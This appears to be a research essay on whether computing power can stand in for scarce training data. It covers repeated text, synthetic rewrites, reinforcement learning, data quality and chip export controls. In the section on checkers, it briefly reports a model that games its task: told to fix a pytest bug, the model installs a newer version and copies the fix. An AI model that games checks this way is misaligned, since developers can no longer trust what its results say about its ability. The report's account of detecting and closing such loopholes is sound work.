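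Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorizing harder. Raising it to ten times the usual value cut the overfitting constant by about 70 percent. It also made models slightly worse when they were trained on each text only once, so it helps only developers with much more compute than text. With 250 million tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At three times that compute, perplexity was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 without it.

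For the 500-billion-parameter model, the simple penalty adds a negligible 0.002 to the loss for two passes over 5 trillion tokens. A version with four constants fits the small runs even better, but for this model it adds 0.025, a third of the distance between the loss and its floor. With strong weight decay, the same version adds practically nothing. These estimates differ so much because the model is 500 times larger than any in the grid of runs used for fitting. The experiments firmly establish that repetition can do harm and that weight decay helps, but they can't show how many passes a frontier model can make without significant harm.

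### When the value of repetition runs out

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied how much extra compute can improve a model trained on a fixed collection of text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added as many as 120 billion more tokens by repeating or paraphrasing the same documents. They defined the effectiveness of an added token as its value relative to a fresh one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

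Their results divide training into three conditions. At first a run is compute-bound, so more passes over the same text still lower the loss. Then it becomes data-bound, and only new text helps. Once the developer has more than enough text, the run is model-bound, and only a larger model helps. Extra passes can make up for missing text only in the first condition, which shrinks as models and datasets grow.

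Muennighoff's formula puts a fixed ceiling on what repetition can add, but in the fit by Qin and colleagues the ceiling falls as models get larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can add the equivalent of at most about four extra copies of the text for a model of 600 million parameters and about two for one of 3 billion. The team concludes that the four-pass rule is right only for models of roughly 3 billion parameters. Extrapolated to 500 billion parameters, their formula gives a quarter of a copy. For a model of that size, the developer with 2.5 trillion tokens, or five per parameter, could get the equivalent of at most about 3.6 trillion, compared with 8.7 trillion under Muennighoff's formula.

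That is again an enormous extrapolation. Still, Qin's and Lovelace's teams both found that repeating text works less well for larger models, even though they used different text and different formulas. This makes computing power a weaker substitute for new text at the frontier, where the models are largest.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford are more optimistic. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), they fixed the text at 200 million tokens and looked for the best result that any amount of compute could achieve. The usual methods soon failed. The loss went up with too many passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with these methods was 3.75.

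Two changes helped. The first was weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength. With it, larger models did better every time, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The second was averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same text, each of which picks up somewhat different patterns. With both changes, the team estimated that the loss would approach a limit of 3.17. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

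The 5.17 figure is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team built had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and had the same effect as having 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the team's settings imply, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Compute can thus replace text here, but very inefficiently, since the same amount could train a single one-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion fresh tokens, a hundred times as much text as the ensemble had.

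Running eight models for every answer would also take a lot of computing power, but this can be reduced. Kim's team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on that text together with the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the computing power to run. Ensembles also reduced the amount of text needed when the team trained an existing model further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2 percent of a single model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

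Kim and colleagues expect their fivefold saving to persist with more text, while Qin and colleagues expect the value of repetition to shrink. The two predictions are compatible because Kim's team lets its models grow without limit and Qin's team keeps model size fixed. But Kim's largest collection had 1.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what a frontier developer uses.

Changing the type of model might also help. Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they overfit on repeated text much less than ordinary models. The paper tests whether altering the text between training passes brings similar benefits to ordinary models. Its own experiments use a model with just 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens.

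### How near is the limit?

Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public text is still the standard one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper projects that developers will use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they train small models on very large amounts of text. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and already allows for repeated passes, so multiplying it by four to account for repetition would count those passes twice.

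In 2022 the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that they pushed the date back partly because developers had learned to use their data better, including by training on the same sources more than once.

The 2026 models whose developers publish their figures are still some way from the limit. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion and a third of the lowest, 100 trillion. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about four times a year in pre-training compute, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. At the compute-optimal mix, four times the compute requires twice the text, so a developer starting from 33 trillion tokens would double its text every year. It would reach 100 trillion tokens in about a year and a half, 300 trillion in a little over three years, and 1,000 trillion in about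 five. A developer would reach these totals sooner if it trained smaller models on more text to save on running costs, and later if it used its extra chips for other stages of training.

Even the Stanford group's methods would not postpone the date by much. If they really made every token as useful as five, and developers kept doubling the amount of text they use each year, the delay would be a little over two years. It would probably be shorter, because Epoch AI has already counted some of the benefit of repetition.

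Some kinds of text are already in short supply. Lovelace and colleagues point to mathematics, code and languages with few written sources, where developers often have enough compute to use orders of magnitude more text than is available. A developer who needs a good model for one of these is in the situation shown in the lower rows of the table, however much text the web holds in total.

A shortage of text would also change what chips are worth. In Hao and Merrill's model of a profit-seeking developer, a fixed supply of text determines the best model size. Cheaper computing then lowers the amount worth spending on training, because the same run costs less and the developer has no use for a bigger one. This result assumes that model size and data can't substitute for each other at all, which is too strict given the experiments above. With some substitution, extra chips would still help, though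 by less and less.

Developers in different countries also face largely the same limit on public text, since most of them can collect the same web pages. The country with the most chips therefore reaches that limit first. Its rivals can keep improving their models by adding chips and ordinary text, while the leader must either use more computing power for each further gain or find a new source of data.

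## Can computing power be used to produce the missing data?

Computing power can produce some kinds of training data but not others. A developer can have a model rewrite existing text, or have it attempt tasks repeatedly and learn from its successful attempts. Rewriting takes little computing power, but it adds only a limited amount of useful data. Repeated attempts can use far more computing power and produce data that nobody had to write, provided a machine can check the answers. Neither method supplies facts that no one has recorded.

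### Three kinds of shortage

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, divides data shortages into three kinds. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. In a shortage of quality, it needs data that teaches the same skills better, such as an expert's worked solution to a hard problem. In a shortage of coverage, the knowledge is missing from the data altogether. For example, a dataset might contain thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

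The scaling laws in the previous section measure data only by the number of tokens and treat the quality and coverage of the text as fixed.

### Rewriting text

To make synthetic text, a developer usually gives a real web page to a model, called the generator, with an instruction such as to turn the page into a list of questions and answers. Software removes faulty outputs, and the developer trains a new model on a mixture of the remaining outputs and original pages.

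*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much real text synthetic rewrites can replace. A model of 300 million parameters was trained on a fixed 200 million tokens from 164,000 web pages. With the best number of passes over the text, its loss was 3.55. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, then rewrote every page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training with the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text to 3.41, where it levelled off. Reaching 3.41 without them would have taken 1.48 times as much real text. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, or nearly 40 for each additional real token they replaced.

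The team did better by joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, which worked as well as having 1.64 times as much real text. Inserting passages of reasoning between the parts of the original page raised the figure to 1.80. For a developer that doubles its text every year, that equals about ten months of growth. This may overstate the gain, because Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens and some of its knowledge may have passed to the small model. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that this transfer doesn't explain the whole gain, but they lacked the resources to train a generator from scratch to test this.

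Rewriting existing text does more for quality. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web text, rewritten web text, invented textbook chapters and mixtures of these. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained only on web text. Models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss as the web-text models five to ten times faster on the larger data budgets. Training on textbook chapters alone gave much worse results.

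The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so a developer who already cleans its data should expect a smaller gain. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rewritten text with curated web text. The team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten as tables, tutorials, mathematical word problems, or questions and answers. On twelve tests, the four mixtures averaged between 14.3 and 15.3, against 13.8 for the best curated collection. When the team removed the original half, only the word problems stayed ahead. Models trained on rewritten text alone did worse on tests of common sense, but adding ordinary web pages restored that ability.

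Kang's team found that a mixture with about 30 percent rewritten text works best, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60 to 80 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that Kang's team measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus's team used test questions, which resemble the rewritten material. As Niklaus and colleagues note, some of the benefit of a high synthetic share may therefore come from practice with the test format.

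Both teams found that using a bigger model to generate training text hardly helps. A model with 27 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with a billion, and in Kang's experiments a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. Variety in the output mattered more. One small model followed its instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word, and it produced worse training data than another model that left about a third of its solutions incomplete.

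Because small generators are good enough, this kind of data costs little. Niklaus's team produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a comparable chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put the bill at $22,000 to $44,000. At the same speed, generating about as many synthetic tokens as the K2 Team used, 10 trillion, would take some 300,000 chip-hours, while a pre-training run the size of K2-Horizon's takes 1.6 to 3.7 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a corpus of similar proportions, with 10 trillion synthetic and 10 trillion web tokens, built with the American developer Arcee AI. Anyone who can afford to train a large model can also afford to rewrite its training text, so the country with the most chips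 gains little advantage from this method.

### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, is another way to produce data. Every attempt produces a transcript, without human writing, of the model solving a problem or failing to solve it.

A developer can reuse these transcripts to train other models. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated the examples for training the final model. The final model was slightly weaker than the specialists in their own fields, but a further round of reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek changed the last step for *DeepSeek-V4*, in which the final model writes its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' predictions on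 them.

Developers have rapidly increased spending on this stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's budget for all training after pre-training had passed 10 percent of the pre-training cost.

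The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published a fuller account in October 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, which produced about 25,000 transcripts and around three billion tokens. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. For the larger model, 56.5 percent of the money went on producing data (43.8 percent on making attempts and 12.7 percent on grading them), and the other 43.5 percent went on adjusting the parameters.

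Xiaomi doesn't give the cost of pre-training. The larger model uses 42 billion parameters per token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices, that would cost between $9 million and $43 million, so reinforcement learning added between 6 and 29 percent to the pre-training cost.

These figures cover single training runs, which account for the smaller part of a laboratory's research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, among other things, but the estimates don't separate these.

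Reinforcement learning also depends on the text used in pre-training. DeepSeek trained the base model for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on web pages and e-books, without adding any synthetic data. Those pages contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this with experiments in which models that had seen more text in pre-training improved faster with each unit of reinforcement learning compute. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget, but the best amount of pre-training text stays close to the amount given by Hoffmann's scaling law. A developer therefore can't make up for missing pre-training text with more reinforcement learning.

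### What people still supply

Somebody has to supply the tasks, the environments and the checkers that score the attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers, who mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. Finding experts to write the tasks was easier than managing them and checking that they hadn't simply used a language model.

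Developers now automate much of this work. DeepSeek generated 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for its V3.2 model. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research assistant trained on data generated fully automatically, without human labelling, and *QUEST* (2026) describes open models trained on synthetic tasks to do similar work. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to ordinary pre-training text without human labels.

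Even so, people made the raw material. Xiaomi's coding tasks come from changes that programmers submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub, existing software, requests from its own employees, and data vendors. Its security tasks, in which the model has to trigger a known bug, draw on a public collection of tens of thousands of bugs that people had confirmed. A model can now write the exercises that people used to write, but it does so from code, files and bug reports that people produced.

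Checkers are harder to automate, because the model learns from any mistakes in them. Tests can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one. Xiaomi therefore had a coding agent attempt each task four times, and a second agent compared the results with the tests and flagged disagreements. Models also find ways around the task. One model was supposed to fix a bug in pytest, a program for testing software, but instead installed a newer version and looked up the fix there. Xiaomi had another agent search for such loopholes and closed them until the agent found no more. *MiMo-V2.6* shows that computing power can improve the checking as well as the attempts, though someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

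Expert demonstrations matter most when the model fails every attempt at a task and so can't begin to learn from practice. A worked example can get it started. Barber and Denain add that examples are the practical choice when good answers are easy to produce but hard to grade. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

### Does quality get harder to raise above human level?

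Forethought argues that developers have so far improved their data mainly by extracting quality that already existed. They filter out bad text, pay experts to show their work and have models rebuild software that people wrote. This approach can at best reach what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. To go higher, a model has to construct examples better than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer, which takes scarce compute.

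According to the essay, this should slow AI progress once, when data passes the ceiling, but not stop it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so models can keep producing better data than their teachers did.

Games are evidence that computing power can produce the missing data when results can be checked perfectly. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules determined who won, so its own games remained good training data even after it had surpassed every human player.

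Without a way to check answers, a more capable model may not produce better training data, even well below expert level. A 27-billion-parameter model contains far more knowledge than a one-billion-parameter model, yet its rewrites of web pages were no more useful for training. This evidence is limited, because rewriting is an easy task and the models trained on the rewrites were small. But it suggests that the ability to check answers matters more than whether the data is above or below human level.

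Much valuable work lies between these cases. When Xiaomi's models design websites, a grader first applies written criteria and then compares several designs for the same request. The designs can improve as long as the grader can tell better ones from worse ones, which is easier than designing. But the grader is also a model, and there is no answer key to check its judgments against.

Forethought concedes that data in many areas has already come close to the ceiling, and writes that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But developers have gone furthest in mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check, so steady progress there doesn't show that progress in legal strategy or scientific judgement will be as steady. The essay also assumes that the handicap above the ceiling stays about the same at every later stage. The handicap would grow if answers to harder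 problems were harder to verify.

### When a lead in chips becomes a lead in data

Whether a lead in computing power produces a lead in data depends on how a developer can tell good data from bad.

| Source of data | What shows that it is good | Does a lead in chips bring a lead in data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web text | The original page and simple filters | Hardly, because small models do it cheaply |
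| Code, mathematics, known software bugs | Tests, fixed answers, crash reports | Yes |
| Office work, design | A model that applies written criteria | Partly, as far as the criteria are sound |
| Work that nobody has recorded | Observation of the people or machines doing it | No |

In the second row, extra chips let a model learn from harder tasks as well as producing extra copies. Suppose a model solves a task once in a hundred tries. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15 percent, so the model usually learns nothing from the task. With 128 attempts, the chance is 72 percent. A developer who can run eight times as many attempts can therefore learn from tasks that are useless to its rival, then use the improved model on harder ones.

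It is uncertain how large this lead can get. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 19,000 times the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Xiaomi still got large gains, and its scores rose steadily as it spent more. But *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that different training methods level off at different levels of performance, so a rival with a better method could overtake a developer with more chips. The lead can also shrink when rivals use a developer's work. Xiaomi has published a set of its environments for anyone to use, and a rival can train on a model's outputs without seeing the transcripts behind them.

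Computing power is much less useful for producing data about work that nobody has recorded. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Collecting these recordings would take little computing power but would require the consent of employers, who may see their data as the one thing competitors can't copy. Software companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

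Better learning methods could reduce how much observation is needed, and Forethought expects AI researchers running on large numbers of chips to find such methods. Computing power would then indirectly help with coverage. But a model that learns a job from one month of recordings instead of a hundred still needs that month of recordings, and the factory or hospital where the work happens can refuse to provide them.

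## Can better data make up for fewer chips?

Better data can make up for fewer chips, but more data of the same quality can do so only if a developer has been training on too little text. Better data and better methods are both compute multipliers, meaning they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. In experiments on small models, six years of improvements to public datasets had about the same effect as using twelve times the compute. But rivals can often use the same improvements, which limits how far a country short of chips can catch up this way.

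### More text or better text

With a fixed amount of compute, training on twice as much text requires a model half the size. At the compute-optimal balance of text and model size, the benefit of a little more text exactly cancels the harm from a slightly smaller model. With much more text, the harm from shrinking the model exceeds the benefit of the added text.

In the earlier example, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens had a loss 0.078 above the floor. If the developer finds another 10 trillion tokens of the same kind but gets no more chips, training on all 20 trillion leaves room for only 250 billion parameters. The smaller model takes less computing power to run, but its loss is slightly worse, at 0.081 above the floor. If the developer instead loses half its chips, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.088 above the floor, using about 6.5 trillion tokens, and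 no amount of extra text of the same quality will improve on that.

More text helps a developer whose model is too big for its data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's older Gopher, with 280 billion, after being trained with the same compute on four times as much text. But once a developer has balanced model size and data, rebalancing them brings no further gain.

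Better text is different. Suppose each token teaches a model as much as q ordinary tokens. D tokens then count as qD in the scaling law but cost no more to process, so a run that uses compute C reaches the same loss as a run on ordinary text with q times the compute:

6 × N × qD = q × C

If the text is twice as good, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens reaches the original loss with half the compute. It is the same size as the original model, so it costs no more to run.

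Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a quality score between 0 and 1 to Hoffmann's formula in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. They trained models on translations and web text, with three amounts of data and seven levels of added noise. As quality fell, the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally. Removing the noise from a dataset that is one-tenth corrupt therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by at most about 1.1. Larger multipliers have to come from choosing text suited to the skills the developer wants the model to learn.

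Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Subramanyam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the value of filtering depends on the compute budget, because a developer with plenty of compute soon has to reuse the filtered text. A developer with few chips doesn't run out so quickly, so strict filtering suits it better.

### Measuring a compute multiplier

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that frontier companies regularly find multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and occasionally of 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, quotes him at length.

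*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer can measure such gains. Its engineers train a ladder of models of increasing size with the existing recipe and fit a curve to their losses:

L = aCᵇ + c

Here c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, and b is negative. The engineers then change the recipe, train again and work out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. They divide that by the compute they used to get the multiplier. They adopt the change only if it reliably helps across the ladder. The small models also have to be trained under the same shortage of data as the final one. Otherwise, a recipe that relies on a small stock of excellent text will look better than it is.

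The multiplier is very sensitive to small differences in loss. With the constants used above, lowering the loss above the floor by 10 percent has the same effect as using 1.8 times the compute. An error of 5 percent in that loss would change the multiplier by about a third.

### Six years of datasets and methods

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much progress came from model recipes and how much came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe and a public dataset, then trained combinations of them with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover the model's design, the training procedure and settings such as the learning rate. The oldest dataset has about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from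 far larger web crawls, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

Researchers can't tell from loss which dataset is better, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Patel and Han therefore used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

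The gains also seem largely independent. In tests of every recipe with every dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A developer with an old recipe can therefore still benefit from new data. But the joint gain is smaller than the product of the two multipliers. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, while the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15 over six years. This may be because the combined recipe needs so little compute to match the 2019 result that the comparison is made at a scale where its advantages are smaller.

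Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. K2-Horizon's pre-training run took about 200,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. Small models have little capacity, so they need carefully chosen text, whereas a very large model may learn well from a mixture with a lot of poor material. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and program code, did worse than the Reddit-based dataset, probably because knowing ordinary English prose helps on the tests. Better recipes may also have helped most by keeping very large training runs stable, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

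Most of the datasets are also selections from the same web crawls. Developers can improve their selection from this fixed stock only until they have found its best text. The experiment didn't test new expert data or synthetic text.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and found that, combined, these accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Most of the changes raised efficiency by less than a factor of two.

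The team then compared how different designs improve with compute. Before 2017 developers mostly used LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, compares the words in a passage with one another directly. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the switch to Transformers was worth 352 times the compute. Adopting Hoffmann's balance between model size and text, in place of an older rule that favoured bigger models, was worth another 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain of 3,360, measured in logarithms. (The match with Patel and Han's 88 percent is a coincidence.)

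| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Measure | Scores on ten easy tests | Loss on held-out text |
| Oldest design | GPT-2, already a Transformer | LSTM |
| Comparison of datasets | One dataset for each year | None |
| Scale | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated to 10²² |

Both studies can be right, because each leaves out the largest gain the other found. Patel and Han begin after the switch to Transformers, which is the largest gain in Gundlach's account, and Gundlach's team did no experiments on datasets, where Patel and Han found their largest gain. Where the two studies overlap, they agree fairly well that changes to the Transformer since its invention have given a modest gain at small scale.

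They differ more on the value of data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers behind it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Citing Patel and Han, they add that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb could matter more. If data gains shrink with scale, the twelvefold figure is too high for a frontier model.

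In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency that ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from how researchers fit the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. Ho's review lists yearly gains of 6, 10 and 20 times from that work, depending on the method.

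Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain tenfold progress a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs aren't that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contributed. He thinks data better explains the most recent progress, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But he calls the extrapolation by Gundlach's team heroic, since it spans about five orders of magnitude.

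*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small modern model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. The essay guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Multiplying the other three factors without cheaper hardware gives a hundredfold gain in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year. The breakdown is only a guess, but the total is well below tenfold progress a year.

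### Does progress multiply compute or replace it?

Anthropic's claim that algorithms multiply compute rather than replace it fits the evidence better at the frontier than below it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of training compute from field-wide progress, advantages of particular developers and differences between individual models.

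Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Shared progress increased effective compute 7.5-fold, while the compute behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold. Between Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the sample, and GPT-4.5, the best late one, the growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

Away from the frontier, by contrast, better methods and data cut the compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15 percent, adjusted for guessing, by a factor of 50. A government can therefore replace a great deal of compute with better methods and data if it wants a competent model for hospitals or offices, but not if it wants the best model in the world. This matters for the race to adopt AI that Chan describes.

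Outsiders estimated the compute of many proprietary models in the sample, although the main result holds without those estimates. The sample also excludes reasoning models, which use extra compute to reason before they answer. With ten of them added, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

Whether a multiplier helps a country catch up also depends on who else has it. With the earlier formula for effective compute, E = A × C, the comparison between two laboratories is

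E₁/E₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (C₁/C₂).

When a laboratory with many chips and one with few use the same method, the gap between them does not narrow. The 7.5-fold gain they shared therefore made both more capable but brought them no closer together. The laboratory with fewer chips can catch up only by using methods or data that its rival lacks.

Gundlach and colleagues infer from their results that larger developers gain more from algorithmic progress. This is true when the baseline is the LSTM, but competing laboratories all use Transformers now, so a tenfold difference in compute between them remains tenfold. The team's own results depend heavily on the baseline, since the same series of models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

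Scale matters for finding the next improvement, because a good idea can look useless in a small experiment. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Canon layers, an addition to the Transformer. An earlier test with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had found no clear gain on ordinary web text. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, models with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison, although the experiment can't show whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. This supports Anthropic's argument that the laboratory with more chips finds better methods sooner. Still, by the paper's conversion, training a model of eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 42,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, which any serious national laboratory can afford. A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle for ideas that show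 a benefit only at the scale of frontier models.

### Do chip shortages make laboratories efficient?

Several authors argue that American restrictions made Chinese developers more efficient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that hardware constraints forced them to pioneer efficient approaches, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also links containment to innovation under constraint. The usual example is DeepSeek's work on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers made up for this by changing how they divided the work among chips. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-billion-parameter model that other Chinese developers built "without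 Premium GPUs".

Chinese laboratories have become more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needs only 27 percent of the operations per token that V3.2 needed at a context of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller successor whose base version has about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as V4-Pro. It uses at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion, and trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images instead of 33 trillion of text. By the six-operations rule, that is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 9.7 × 10²⁴, so DeepSeek roughly matched its flagship with less than half the training compute. Each token of context also takes about a quarter as much working memory as in the smaller V4 model, so the same chips can serve more users.

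DeepSeek credits part of this to better data. Its engineers went beyond quality scores from small experiments and ran a series of progressively larger ones to study how different collections work together. They removed machine-written text that mostly restates other text, because it may do harm over a long training run. After pre-training, all the substantive changes were in the data, and DeepSeek introduced no new algorithms. The score on DeepSWE, the software engineering test, rose from 54.4 for the smaller V4 model to 74.2, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0. Finding and producing this data also used some of DeepSeek's limited compute.

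None of this proves that the shortage caused the efficiency. In the data collected by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do. Their coefficients imply about 7 times as much for Alibaba's Qwen models and 23 times for 01.AI, the company Kai-Fu Lee founded. Microsoft and Nvidia, two American companies with no shortage of chips, have the highest figures, at about 60 times each. These numbers partly reflect the kinds of models each company released. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, are small and rely heavily on synthetic data. The data also ends in March 2025. Still, if scarcity were the main cause of efficiency, we would expect Chinese developers to be clearly ahead.

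Companies with many chips also have good reasons to save compute. Doubling efficiency is worth far more to OpenAI than to a laboratory that spends a twentieth as much on compute. A shortage probably affects what engineers work on more than how hard they look for savings. DeepSeek's work on the H800 recovered performance that its chips would otherwise have lost, but a chip's total capacity limits that kind of saving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which the firms affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Because the study covers chip companies, it is weak evidence about whether controls lead AI laboratories to train models more efficiently.

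The savings haven't fully offset the shortage either. DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train, at a cost its developer reported as $5.6 million, but it still followed the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the figures against a standard cost model, which predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

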